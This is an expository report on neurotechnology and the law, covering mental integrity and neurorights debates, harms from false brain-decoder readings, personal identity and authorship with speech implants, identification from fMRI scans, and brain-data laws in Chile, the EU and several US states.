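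Ligthart argues convincingly that the right to mental integrity should not require a direct effect on the brain. The European Court has already applied that right to bullying, threats and defamation, all of which reach people through their senses. Ligthart also rejects requiring harm, because that would allow someone to secretly pass small currents through people's brains to make them happier or less aggressive. Ligthart would protect people against any *significant* mental interference without consent. How direct or harmful the interference was would affect how strong a justification the state needed. The right could be broad because it would allow exceptions, unlike the absolute protection of the *forum internum*.

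It is hard to decide what counts as significant. Wearing perfume may slightly alter a colleague's mood, but few people think the law should forbid it. Cassinadri's example of a perfume that made everyone fall in love with its wearer would be a stronger case for prohibition. Cassinadri still requires harm, but asks whether the influence bypasses a person's reasoning instead of whether it is direct.

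The third case is a closed loop, in which a device reads the brain and responds by changing what the person receives. For example, a video app could use a headset's signal to choose the next clip and gradually learn what keeps the wearer watching when tired. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* distinguishes technologies that "read from" the brain from those that "write to" it. The app only reads from the brain in this sense, but it still influences the wearer through the clips it chooses.

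This is the strongest of the three cases for Bublitz and Merkel, because the app exploits moments of weakness and the wearer may not know it. It also fits Lavazza's definition exactly, since the company reads the brain to influence the person. It still falls outside Ienca and Andorno's definition of mental integrity, but they propose another right, to "psychological continuity", that might cover it. This right protects a person's habitual thoughts and preferences against changes made without consent, including harmless ones that the person doesn't notice. Their example is advertising with subliminal images.

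If the device stimulated the brain instead of choosing videos, and harmed the wearer, all three definitions would apply. The table assumes the person did not consent.

| Case | Harmful alteration | Loss of control | Wide definition | Mental privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret decoding of one scan | No | No | Yes, if the aim is to influence the person | Breached |
| Headset that shows its reading to the wearer | No, even if it causes distress | Only if it undermines control or exploits a weakness | Yes, if the aim is to influence the person | Breached by the unwanted recording |
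| Loop that chooses what the wearer sees | No, unless it also manipulates the brain directly | Yes, if the influence is severe | Yes | Breached by the unwanted recording |

Consent would change many of these judgments, but someone who agrees to be recorded hasn't necessarily agreed to let the recording be used to influence them. A user might let an app measure their attention without knowing that it uses the result to keep them watching.

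### The dispute over "neurorights"

In 2017, Ienca and Andorno introduced the word "neuroright" and proposed four such rights: mental privacy, mental integrity, psychological continuity and cognitive liberty, which includes the freedom to refuse neurotechnology. They argue that existing rights may not be enough, because people can't filter what their brain activity reveals the way they can choose what to put in an email. EEG can also identify a person, much as a fingerprint does. Ordinary privacy rules protect information that has already left the person, but Ienca and Andorno also want to protect the brain activity that produces it.

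About half a year later, 25 researchers coordinated by Rafael Yuste and Sara Goering called in *Nature* for new clauses in international treaties (Ienca, *On Neurorights*, 2021). Yuste's Neurorights Initiative at Columbia University then campaigned for rights to personal identity, free will, mental privacy, equal access to mental enhancement, and protection from algorithmic bias. *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* reports that the Neurorights Foundation later examined seven human rights treaties and found that they did not adequately protect brain data.

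Bublitz has proposed a new right himself, but he wants the campaign for these five to stop. The Initiative argues that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights contains nothing to deal with neurotechnology because its drafters could not have imagined it in 1948. Bublitz (2022) replies in *Novel Neurorights* that this doesn't follow, because lawmakers write human rights in abstract terms so that they will apply to cases nobody foresaw.

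Bublitz also finds the proposed rights badly defined. "Personal identity" might mean being the same person over time, having a certain character or belonging to a group. The right to free will would give people "ultimate control" over their decisions, but philosophers have argued for centuries about whether anyone has that. Bublitz considers mental privacy clearer but redundant, because the general right to privacy already covers the mind. Bublitz asks why brain data should have stronger protection than search histories or phone location records.

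Adding human rights also has drawbacks. Human rights limit what elected governments can do, and strict rules on brain data could obstruct medical research or criminal investigations. If every worthy aim became a human right, the term would lose its force. In 1984, the legal scholar Philip Alston proposed tests for new human rights. Among other things, a new right should protect something fundamentally important, add to existing law without repeating it, be able to attract very wide international agreement, and be precise enough to create identifiable duties. Bublitz concludes that none of the five proposed rights passes these tests.

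*The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* reports that Alegre, another critic, said new or amended rights don't make sense. In *Protecting the mental realm*, Istace similarly wants scholars to establish what existing rights cover before they claim a need for new ones. According to *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment*, the dominant view in the literature is that existing rights cover most foreseeable cases.

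Bublitz's detailed criticism concerns Yuste's list, and Ienca and Andorno maintain that their own four rights meet Alston's criteria, according to *A Latin American perspective on neurodiplomacy*. Ienca also defends new rights by pointing to genetics, where a 1997 UNESCO declaration introduced a right not to know one's own genetic information. But Ienca concedes much of what Bublitz wanted by accepting that the simplest approach is to treat neurorights as updated interpretations of existing rights, unless they pass tests like Alston's.

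Andorno now thinks the question of whether the rights are new is mostly theoretical, and believes that Article 8 already protects neural data. Andorno still argues for specific legislation, because companies and users would know their legal position much sooner than they would through the courts. Cases take years and usually settle only one dispute, and the European Court has ruled that it can't derive from the Convention a right that was absent at the outset.

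Bublitz asks what makes brain data special, and why a company shouldn't buy motor cortex recordings from consumers to improve brain-controlled games. A good answer came three years later, when Kunz and colleagues showed that implants in speech motor cortex pick up words that people say silently. Nothing suggests that a gaming headset could do this, but someone who sells recordings from an implant may be selling a record of their silent speech without realising it. This supports strict rules on brain recordings, whether or not those rules take the form of a new human right.

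The critics have the better argument about mental integrity. Privacy rights already cover the secretly decoded scan. Ienca and Andorno's definition of mental integrity wouldn't cover the headset display or the video app, but the right that the European Court already recognises might. Ligthart warns that if judges adopted the narrower definition instead, people would have less protection than they do now.

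### Harm from a false reading

Some harms require a decoder that works. Nobody can steal a PIN or identify a journalist's source with software that produces the same output when given noise instead of a brain recording. But even a weak decoder could expose the source if the police already had a short list of names, as in the earlier example of the hiding places.

A closed loop may need even less accuracy. The video app could label tiredness as interest and still keep people watching, as long as the signal helped it predict which clips would hold their attention.

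Other harms arise when people believe a wrong reading. An employer might dismiss someone because a headset wrongly labelled them dishonest, and police might pursue an innocent suspect because of the result of a recognition test. Listeners might blame a speech implant's user for a sentence that the decoder got wrong. Better decoders will make fewer mistakes, but people will trust them more, so each mistake may do more damage.

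The proposed neurorights deal poorly with false readings. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, a review of speech implants, would extend mental privacy to cases where a poor decoder voices something the user didn't mean to share. This suits words the user was silently thinking better than words the decoder invented, because an invented thought isn't private information about anyone. A false report to an employer also doesn't alter the worker's neural signals or take away control of their thoughts.

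Older law is more useful here. Article 12 of the Universal Declaration protects honour and reputation as well as privacy. Ligthart describes a case in which the European Court held that publishing defamatory statements and sexual photographs in the media had harmed a person's psychological integrity. A worker whose employer circulated a false brain reading could make a similar argument.

Proving that the reading was false would be harder, because the worker can't show what they were actually thinking. Their lawyer could ask for the decoder to be run on noise, the test that exposed the EEG-to-text systems. If it still labelled the worker dishonest, the employer could hardly claim that the label came from the worker's brain.

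## What does decoding mean for personal identity?

Philosophers use "personal identity" to mean both what makes a woman of seventy the same person she was at seven and the traits, values and memories that make her who she is. Decoding also raises the question of whether anyone else could be better placed than she is to say what she thought or meant. Recording a brain doesn't affect whether someone remains the same person, but it may change how people understand themselves. The language models in speech implants already help select the words spoken on a user's behalf.

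### Staying the same person

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a machine that scans a traveller's body, destroys it and builds an exact replica on Mars. The replica remembers the traveller's life and carries on with the traveller's plans. Parfit uses the idea of psychological continuity to analyse whether the traveller has survived. People have direct connections with their past selves when they remember an experience, carry out an earlier intention or keep a belief. Connectedness is strong when the number of connections from one day to the next is at least half the number in almost any actual person's life. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness, so a woman of seventy can be continuous with the girl she once was, even if she has forgotten most of her childhood.

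If the machine leaves the original alive, two people are continuous with the traveller, and they can't both be that one person. Parfit therefore says that identity requires a chain of continuity that doesn't branch, and concludes that continuity matters more than identity.

Recording someone's brain doesn't break this chain. When someone secretly decodes the volunteer's scan to learn which political speech she was following, she still has the same memories, plans and beliefs afterwards. The transcript isn't a second branch either, because it has no memories or intentions. David DeGrazia's *Human Identity and Bioethics* (2005) holds instead that people persist as living human animals. On that view the volunteer also persists, because a scan doesn't end the animal's life.

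A device that feeds its readings back to the wearer could gradually change what they like or believe, as a new job can, but gradual change doesn't break the chain of psychological connections. The right to "psychological continuity" that Ienca and Andorno propose is much easier to violate, because a change can violate it even when nobody would doubt that the wearer is still the same person.

### The story people tell about themselves

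An amnesiac who asks "Who am I?" wants to know which person they are, while a confused adolescent wants to know what they believe and value. In *The Constitution of Selves*, first published in 1996, Schechtman (2018) complains that philosophers have concentrated on the amnesiac's question. According to Metapsychology's review, Schechtman thinks the adolescent's question, rather than the amnesiac's, bears on matters such as blame and compensation. Schechtman's answer is that people make themselves who they are by organising their experience as an implicit story. DeGrazia also thinks this narrative identity is usually what people care about in practice.

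Schechtman requires the story to fit the basic facts, so a man who sincerely believes he fought at Waterloo is still not a veteran of the battle. Decoding could matter because it might provide evidence about whether a person's story is accurate. Suppose a man thinks he has forgiven his brother, but a future decoder repeatedly finds angry sentences in his inner speech when the two meet. He has a reason to revise his story if the output is accurate, but if a language model supplied the anger, the revision may make a true story false.

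Not everyone accepts that people need such a story. The philosopher Galen Strawson describes "Episodic" people, who don't experience their lives as a continuing narrative. Mackenzie (2010) uses the autobiography of Elyn Saks, a law professor with schizophrenia, to question whether Strawson's idea is coherent, but also criticises Schechtman for blurring the difference between having a self-narrative and being autonomous. That difference matters for decoding because an intrusive or delusional thought can be part of someone's life story without being a thought they endorse. Schechtman later moved away from requiring the ability to tell stories. The interview *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative* discusses Schechtman's 2014 book, which compares identity to a piece of music that unfolds over time.

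There is some evidence that a device can disturb or strengthen a person's self-understanding just by reading their brain. In *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six patients whose implants gave them advice based on their brain activity, such as a warning of a coming seizure. They found that the implants could strengthen a patient's sense of self and control, but could also cause severe distress, a feeling of lost control and a "rupture" of identity. The implants did not decode words. Living with epilepsy and having brain surgery may also have contributed, and six interviews can't separate the causes.

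For people who can't speak, lacking a decoder may be a bigger threat to identity than using one. For *What is It Like to Communicate While Locked-In?*, van Balen, van Grunsven and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who had experienced locked-in syndrome, which leaves a person conscious but almost completely paralysed. They also interviewed eight relatives and ten health professionals. When communication failed, patients and the people around them risked no longer recognising each other as full persons. Van Balen's team calls this mutual recognition "relational personhood". Only three of the eight patients had taken part in research on communication implants, so the study supports the value of communication in general more than the value of decoding.

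The man this report has called T15 has since let researchers publish his name, Casey Harrell. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface* (Harrell and Card), he writes through his implant that what "really gutted" him was waking up unable to sing to his two-year-old daughter. She is now seven, and he can read to her, help with problems at school and join in the family's games of Wordle. He writes that he "cannot fathom" life without the device. Losing the decoder would probably damage his sense of who he is far more than being recorded by it would.

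Harrell wrote that account with one of the device's developers, and his experience may be unusually good. There is little broader evidence. *What is it like to use a BCI?* (Kögel, Jox and Friedrich, 2020) draws on nine interviews. Starke reviewed such research in *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* and found a "critical gap" on agency, self-perception and personal identity.

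### When the decoder and the person disagree

On a traditional view that goes back to Descartes, people have a kind of access to their own experiences that nobody else can have. In an example from *Brainreading of perceptual experiences*, someone reports seeing a pink elephant. There may be no elephant, but on this view nobody is entitled to deny that the person has the experience of seeing one. The article examines whether brain imaging could let a scientist know what someone is seeing or hallucinating as well as that person does, or even better.

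The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011) that people have less privileged access to their own thoughts than they suppose. In his view, they work out their own thoughts by interpreting evidence, much as they work out other people's, but they have more evidence to go on, including their own inner speech and mental images. If he is right, a decoder that recovered inner speech would capture some of the evidence that used to be available only to the thinker, but not the thinker's knowledge of what the words were for.

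When a person's report conflicts with a decoder's output, it conflicts with a statistical estimate. Either can be wrong, so a court or a doctor would have to ask how reliable each one is. Describing the conflict as the brain contradicting its owner is an example of what Mudrik and Maoz, in *Me & My Brain*, call the "double-subject fallacy", which treats a brain and a person as two subjects with different opinions, as in "my brain knew before I did".

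Suppose someone has been thinking about one of five equally likely topics. They say it was the sea, and a decoder picks the office. The decoder is right 60% of the time and sincere reports are right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and spread evenly over the other four topics, the odds that it was the sea rather than the office are

(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.0125 × 0.60) ≈ 13 to 1

If the person has a reason to lie, and reports like theirs are right only half the time, the odds become (0.50 × 0.10) / (0.125 × 0.60), or 2 to 3, and the office is the better guess. The examiner believes the decoder only because they have stopped trusting the person, so a suspicious enough examiner could justify believing quite a poor decoder.

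Researchers can measure the 60% accuracy when they choose the topic themselves, but for a spontaneous thought they usually have only the person's report to check the decoder against. If a decoder was trained on someone's reports and tested by whether it agreed with them, there is no obvious reason to trust it over those reports.

When a decoder and a person disagree about what the person was thinking, independent evidence can sometimes show which to believe. If T12 had denied using words to remember the sequence of arrows, for example, the researchers would have had fair grounds to doubt her, because the classifier's answers matched the moves she had to make and the other tests supported the same conclusion. That would justify believing a decoder about whether particular words passed through someone's mind. Each other kind of claim would need similar checks.

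Sometimes the decoder and the person are both right. In the experiments on people with aphantasia, the decoder identified what they were trying to imagine, and they correctly reported that they saw no picture.

Beliefs and wishes are harder to decode. Someone who silently says "I could kill him" may be joking, quoting a film or struggling with an unwanted thought. A friend would work out which by considering the person's character and situation. *Neurorights versus externalism about mental content* points out that fMRI decoding looks for correlations between mental states and brain states, without applying a psychological theory or replicating the other person's state of mind. The "externalism" in the title is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the world outside the head. If two brothers look alike and a woman has met only one of them, her thought "he seems kind" is about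 the one she met, and a perfect record of her brain might not show which brother that was.

People also normally find out what they want by thinking about the thing in question, not by checking which sentences have gone through their head. When a woman is asked whether she wants to leave her job, she thinks about the job, and her answer partly settles what she wants. A decoder might show that she has silently said "I quit" every morning for a month. That would be worth telling her, if she had agreed to the recording, but it wouldn't show that she had decided to leave.

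### Whose words are they?

Everyday use of a speech implant raises the question of whether the words it produces are the user's own. Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, point out that speakers often have only a "hazy" intention, such as to agree with someone, and find the words as they go. The user may therefore have no finished sentence in mind to compare with the implant's output. A robotic arm is easier to judge, because a user who wants to pick up a cup can see whether the arm has done it.

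Maslen and Rainey therefore argue that a sentence belongs to the user if they would endorse it on reflection, knowing how the device may have shaped it. They might endorse it because it fits their character or because they have other reasons for standing by it. On this account, a user can own a sentence that the software mostly predicted, and may reject one that it decoded perfectly, such as an intrusive thought.

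This is a good account of whether a sentence represents someone, but it is too generous about whether they wrote it. A person might gladly keep a decoder's remark that is wittier than the one they attempted, as a novelist keeps an editor's improvement. In a witness statement, the same change would be serious because the court needs to know what the witness was trying to say. Maslen and Rainey accept that important decisions may call for stricter checks.

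Harrell's text system lets him make such checks, because he can correct the words with his gaze or a cursor before deciding whether to play them aloud. Maslen and Rainey had expected continuous synthetic speech, unlike a text message, to have no draft stage. Card and colleagues report that Harrell corrected 23,566 sentences and changed 12.7% of the words in them, or one or two words in a typical sentence.

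But those were only about 28% of the sentences that came out wrong. Harrell rated most of the others "mostly correct", which for him meant at least about two thirds of the words were right. One was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". A reader can't tell which of these words he attempted, and the researchers had no independent way to check his ratings. When he lets a sentence like this stand, he may only be keeping the conversation moving, so others shouldn't treat it as his endorsement of every word.

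Language models can contribute far more than this. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* describes Bradford Smith, who has ALS and a brain implant from Elon Musk's Neuralink. He has used Musk's chatbot Grok to draft replies on the social network X. Harrell's software chooses among sentences that fit the sounds he tried to make, while a chatbot can supply an opinion that the user hadn't formed. Smith can still adopt a draft as his own, as a politician adopts a speechwriter's text. But his readers would be wrong to take its phrasing as evidence of what was going on in his brain.

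Other designs rely less on the language model. The voice decoder that Wairagkar's group built for Harrell predicts sounds instead of choosing words from a vocabulary. Wairagkar told Naddaf that people also use interjections and other expressive sounds, which a dictionary would exclude. But listeners often misunderstood the decoder's output.

Decoding brain activity directly into voice also removes the user's chance to review a sentence before it is spoken. Harrell nevertheless lists it among the three improvements he most wants, along with a portable device and a wireless one. He has a point, since people with ordinary voices don't review their sentences either, but correct themselves after saying the wrong thing. Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, want users to control when the decoder is engaged.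 But the review *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* notes that requiring a signal to start can conflict with fast, continuous speech. A quick way to stop or retract a sentence would interfere less.

Identity involves the sound of a person's voice as well as their choice of words. Fierce Biotech's *Using AI and brain implants, researchers reconnect ALS patient* quotes Harrell as saying of his recreated voice, "It feels a lot like me". *The tongue may not move, but the voice will*, a small 2026 feasibility study, found a similar response to voice clones made without brain recordings. People facing major tongue surgery and their relatives gave some of their highest ratings to whether the clone felt like the patient's own voice. A familiar voice can restore part of someone's identity, but it also makes a decoding error sound more like something they meant.

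The device might call a nurse a thief when the user was trying to say something harmless. Maslen and Rainey separate responsibility for producing an utterance from blame for its content. A user who knows that the device makes mistakes, and plays a sentence aloud without reading it, may be partly responsible for upsetting the nurse, but he doesn't deserve blame for an opinion he never held. Maslen and Rainey also argue that he can be responsible without feeling like the author, because people can knowingly control a device and still feel estranged from what it does.

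The designers bear some responsibility too, because they decide how much weight the language model gets. Their software could underline the words where the language model outweighed the recording, and log whether the user confirmed the sentence. This wouldn't prevent the insult, but it would help the nurse find out where it came from.

### Recognising someone from their scan

"Identity" also has an everyday, factual meaning, as in an identity check. In 2015 Emily Finn and colleagues showed that software could recognise people from fMRI scans. For each person, it measured how strongly the activity in every pair of brain regions rose and fell together. To identify a new scan with connection pattern a, it compared that pattern with each pattern bⱼ on file and chose

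the person j with the highest correlation(a, bⱼ)

*Spine-prints*, a 2026 paper that extends the idea to the spinal cord, reports identifying up to 95% of 126 people at rest, without decoding their thoughts. Guessing would be right less than 1% of the time.

Later tests have mostly strengthened the result. *Spatially localized fMRI metrics as predictive and highly distinct state-independent fingerprints* reports 100% accuracy in matching two resting scans from each of 399 people, although the scans were at most two days apart. *Functional connectome fingerprinting across the lifespan* found that the method worked in 483 people aged 18 to 89, with weaker matches in middle age than in early adulthood or old age. *High-accuracy individual identification using a “thin slice” of the functional connectome* (Byrge and Kennedy, 2019) identified people using as few as 40 of 64,620 connections. No particular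 connection or network was essential, so deleting a few revealing connections from a file wouldn't make it anonymous.

Brain recordings may identify a person partly by the shape of their brain. *Spurious correlations in surface-based functional brain imaging* reports that correlations between neighbouring points follow the folds of an individual's cortex, and warns that very detailed connection patterns could identify people by those folds. This weakens the claim that everyone has a unique pattern of brain activity, but it doesn't reduce the privacy risk, because the person is just as recognisable.

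In all these tests, the software could put a name to a new scan only because it had another scan of the same person on file. But anyone with a named hospital scan could try to match it to a supposedly anonymous research recording and, if they succeeded, learn whatever a decoder could extract from the recording.

A match doesn't settle Parfit's question about survival. If his machine left the traveller alive on Earth, the traveller and the replica on Mars would start out with the same pattern of connections, so the software would identify them as the same person.

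## Which laws protect brain recordings and what is inferred from them?

By December 2026 Chile, the European Union and at least five American states had laws that protect brain recordings to some extent. Most of these laws treat a recording as another kind of sensitive consumer data. They mainly restrict companies, which can usually lift the main restriction by getting the person's consent. The American laws apply mostly to consumer devices such as EEG headsets, which reveal much less than implants or fMRI. Doctors and researchers, who hold the more revealing recordings, follow separate health and research rules.

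### What each law covers

The table shows whether each law covers the raw signals, whether it covers what a decoder infers from them, who must follow it, and whether consent lifts the protection.

| Law | In force | Raw signals | Decoded content | Whom it binds | Does consent lift it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | October 2021 | Yes | Yes | The state, and companies in at least one case | The text doesn't mention consent |
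| EU data protection law (GDPR) | May 2018 | Yes, as personal data | Yes, with extra protection for some topics | Companies and most public bodies | Usually |
| EU AI Act, banned uses | February 2025 | No | Emotions inferred at work or in education | Suppliers and users of AI | No |
| Colorado | August 2024 | Yes, though perhaps only if used to identify people | Probably | Companies above a certain size | Yes |
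| California, consumer law | January 2025 | Yes | Probably | Companies above a certain size | The company can often proceed until the person objects |
| Montana | October 2025 | Yes | Probably | Companies | Yes, with separate consent for new uses |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Only from the brain and spinal cord | Probably | Companies | Yes |
| California, workplace law | Due January 2027 | Yes | Emotions, whatever data they come from | Public and private employers | No |

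The American definitions cover information that comes from measuring the nervous system but do not mention decoders, so we can often say only that they probably cover a decoder's output. A sentence decoded from EEG seems to fit. But if the software would have written the same sentence from noise, a company could fairly argue that the sentence did not come from the measurement. That argument would fail in Europe, because the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, whether true or false. The GDPR also lets people demand that a company correct its mistakes, so a worker whom a headset had wrongly labelled dishonest could demand a correction.

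### Chile and the Emotiv case

Chile's constitutional amendment, printed in Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.383* (2021), requires science and technology to serve people and respect their physical and psychological integrity. It instructs lawmakers to protect brain activity, and information derived from it, in particular. The amendment leaves the details to an ordinary statute, but *Neuroderechos en Chile* (2026), a critical study of the reform, describes the bill as still pending. A new general data protection law, partly modelled on the EU's, was due to take effect on 1 December 2026.

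Guido Girardi, one of the senators who proposed the amendment, was also the first to test it in court. In March 2022 he received an Insight, a wireless EEG headband made by the San Francisco company Emotiv. He had to accept the company's terms to use it. Emotiv stored his recordings in its cloud, and with the free licence he couldn't export them. He argued that someone could hack the data, sell it, trace it back to him or use it for purposes he hadn't agreed to. He also objected that Emotiv kept brain data for research even after a user closed their account.

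Emotiv replied that Girardi had given express consent and that these risks were hypothetical. It said its research data were anonymous, which would make them mere statistics under Chilean law.

In August 2023 the Supreme Court of Chile (2023) rejected the argument about statistics. It held that customers who accept a device's terms do not thereby give the prior, express and informed consent that research on people requires. The company needs specific consent that states the purpose of the research. The court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's recordings and told the health and customs authorities to assess the device. It did not grant Girardi's request to halt sales until Emotiv changed its privacy policy.

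The ruling shows that a court can protect raw brain recordings without proof that anyone can decode them, since the judges made no finding on what Girardi's EEG revealed. The amendment's contribution is less clear. The court called it a direct mandate for protection, but the rule on consent came from an older research law, and the judges also relied on the lack of a customs certificate.

### Five American states

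Colorado was the first state to act. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) adds neural data to the sensitive data covered by the state's privacy act, so companies must get consent before they process it. The lawmakers reasoned that users can't choose which neural information to disclose and are unlikely to understand how much others can decode from it "currently or in the future".

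The act doesn't make clear whether it covers neural data that isn't used to identify people. It classes neural data as "biological data", which it defines as data that someone uses, or intends to use, for "identification purposes". A company that decodes its customers' moods but never uses the recordings to recognise anyone could argue that the act doesn't apply. The opposite reading is at least as good, because the act states without qualification that biological data includes neural data. The lawmakers also found that neural data always contains information that may link it to a person, and research on recognising people from their scans gives that finding some support.

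California's consumer law covers information that comes from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system and is "not inferred from nonneural information" (Mahoney, *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, 2024). It relies less on prior consent than Colorado's law does. People can tell a business to use their sensitive data only as far as its service requires (CalMatters, *SB 1223*, 2024), but this right doesn't apply if the business doesn't intend to infer anything about them. A company that only stores raw EEG may therefore not have to honor such requests until it runs a decoder.

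Connecticut's definition leaves out the peripheral nervous system, so it would not cover a wristband that picks up signals on their way to the hand, though California's law probably does. Montana extended its genetic privacy law to "neurotechnology data", but excluded physical effects of brain activity such as pupil dilation. Lost Coast Outpost's *Would You Trust Your Boss With Data About Your Brain?* (2026) lists Vermont as a fifth state with some protection.

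In California, companies can still sell a person's brain data unless that person objects. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped companies selling sensitive data. Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales* reports that he considered a "categorical ban" to be "a step too far". Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey and Virginia banned or heavily restricted the sale of certain sensitive information that year, according to Consumer Reports' *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data*.

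Newsom did sign a stricter law for workplaces. Under the text published in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), employers may not use AI surveillance tools to collect workers' neural data or infer their emotions, even if the workers agree. This is sensible because workers who refuse might lose their jobs. However, the maximum penalty is only $500 per violation, and some aircraft and defence work is exempt.

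The workplace law also allows tools that "ensure safety", but the clause is so loosely worded that its scope is uncertain. Lost Coast Outpost reads the bill as allowing employers to collect brain data for safety. On that reading, mining and trucking firms could keep using headbands that monitor alertness.

### Two European laws

The GDPR does not mention neural data. An EEG recording is personal data if someone can link it to a person, but it gets the strictest protection only if it falls into a listed category. The categories include health, political opinions, religious beliefs, sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify people. A recording from a medical scan clearly qualifies as health data, while one from a gaming headset might not.

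Information decoded from a brain recording can qualify as sensitive data even if the recording itself doesn't. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data such as the name of someone's partner count as sensitive if they indirectly reveal a sensitive fact. A decoded sentence about a person's depression would therefore get extra protection, but one about lunch would not. As with the narrow definition of "thought", nobody can tell which rule applies until the recording has been decoded. Explicit consent usually lifts the extra protection, though regulators doubt that employees can freely give it to an employer. Police investigations fall under a separate EU directive.

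The AI Act regulates how people use AI, whether or not they have consent. It bans systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. If EEG counts as biometric data, as the Act's broad definition of the term suggests, an employer in the EU couldn't make staff wear the anxiety headset described earlier. The ban wouldn't cover a headset that measures fatigue, because the Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion.

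The Act also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, and its preamble mentions brain–computer interfaces as one possible means of doing this. The ban might cover a video app that exploits its users' tiredness, if someone could prove the harm. Neither ban addresses decoding words or pictures as such.

### UNESCO, Congress and unfinished work

In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It recommends that governments require informed consent to collect and use neural data, advises against non-medical use in children, and warns about employers monitoring workers' brains. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) points out that the Recommendation contains no enforceable prohibitions, and that it is valuable because it sets a shared standard and encourages countries to change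 their laws. UNESCO's constitution requires member states to submit recommendations to their national authorities within a year, but those authorities don't have to act on them.

Stanford Law School also questions the emphasis on consent. A person may neither understand nor control the probabilistic guesses a decoder makes about their mental states, so it is hard to say what they agreed to. The problem is most serious with stored recordings, because even the company storing them doesn't know what later software will find.

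The United States has no federal law on neural data. The MIND Act, which three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025, would order the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to study the subject and report to Congress. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse if it hasn't passed by the end of the present Congress on 3 January 2027. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, but only case by case.

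More state laws are likely. Lost Coast Outpost reports that Alabama, Illinois, New York, Vermont and Virginia considered bills in 2026. Farahany chairs a committee of the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, and is working on a neural privacy proposal, according to The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*.

International work on governing brain data consists of guidance rather than treaties. In October 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a paper on the subject that drew on data protection officials and neurotechnology experts (described in LaCasse, *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*).

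### A headset company decodes its old recordings

Suppose a woman buys an EEG headset in 2022 to track her concentration. She accepts the terms, uses it for a year and forgets about it, but the company keeps the raw recordings. In December 2026 it runs a new decoder on them to estimate her risk of depression.

Under the GDPR, that estimate is health data. The company would normally need her explicit consent for this purpose, and her agreement to concentration tracking wouldn't count. It would also have to justify keeping the recordings, because companies must delete personal data they no longer need. The rules on reuse and storage are looser for scientific research, so the company could face fewer limits if it can present its project as research.

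Colorado's 2024 act applies to any processing after it took effect, including running the decoder on older recordings. The company needs the customer's consent, and under the state's privacy act, accepting general terms isn't enough. If the company argued that it wasn't using the data to identify anyone, it would still face the privacy act's requirement to get consent before using personal data for an incompatible new purpose. Connecticut's law would also require consent, and Montana's would require separate, express consent because the decoder goes beyond the headset's original purpose.

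California regulations require a company to get consent before using a customer's data in ways she wouldn't reasonably expect, which probably includes using data from a concentration gadget to screen for depression. For a use closer to the original purpose, the company might only have to notify her and let her object, which is weak protection if she no longer reads its emails.

She could also ask the company to delete what it holds. California's right to deletion used to cover only information a business had collected *from* a person, which includes the recordings but perhaps not the depression score. A law passed in 2026 extends the right to information collected *about* the person, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). That should make it easier for her to have the score deleted.

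In Chile she could cite the Emotiv ruling, in which the judges wrote that information collected for one purpose should not be used for another without the person's knowledge and approval. They were interpreting a law on research, so a company with a purely commercial project might argue that the ruling doesn't apply to it. In an American state without a neural data law or a general privacy law, she might have to rely on the FTC, whose case would be strongest if the company had broken a promise about how it would use her data.

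The company might try to avoid these laws by removing her name from the recording. The GDPR and the state laws don't apply to data that nobody can trace to a person, but a brain recording may still be traceable without a name. The Chilean court went further and required consent for research even where a company says the data are anonymous.

If a headset could ever transcribe her silent speech, the American laws would treat the transcript much like the depression score, although the transcript would be far more intrusive. These consumer laws wouldn't stop police with a warrant from taking the recordings.

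### Should neural data have its own rules?

Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, agrees that neural data need protection but argues that protecting them is far from enough, because many of the new definitions are too narrow and companies can learn a great deal about people's minds from other data. Suppose a virtual-reality headset estimates which adverts excite its wearer. California's rules on neural data apply if the estimate comes from EEG, but not if the company gets the same estimate from eye movements, because the law excludes anything inferred from nonneural information. A phone that records what someone reads, types and buys may reveal more about them than a cheap EEG headset does.

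Defenders of special rules compare neural data with genetic data, for which many legislatures have written separate laws. *Integrating Mental Privacy within Data Protection Laws* calls this position "neuro-exceptionalism" and favours specific statutes over a new human right. In *Mental privacy*, Szoszkiewicz and Yuste stress how revealing the recordings are and write that consumer devices can infer inner language, sexual orientation and other things. The noise tests on EEG-to-text systems showed that this claim is much too strong for inner language. Colorado's point that people can't control what they disclose is sounder, but it also applies to measurements of pupils and heart rate.

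The case against Solove is stronger for implants, because they can pick up silent speech and no phone can. That is a good reason to give implants strict rules of their own. Solove has the better argument about consumer headsets, at least while they measure little more than tiredness and focus.

A law can also regulate the inference, whatever data it comes from. California's workplace law bars employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, whether from EEG, webcam video or the tone of their emails. The MIND Act would have the FTC study eye tracking, heart rate and similar data alongside neural data.

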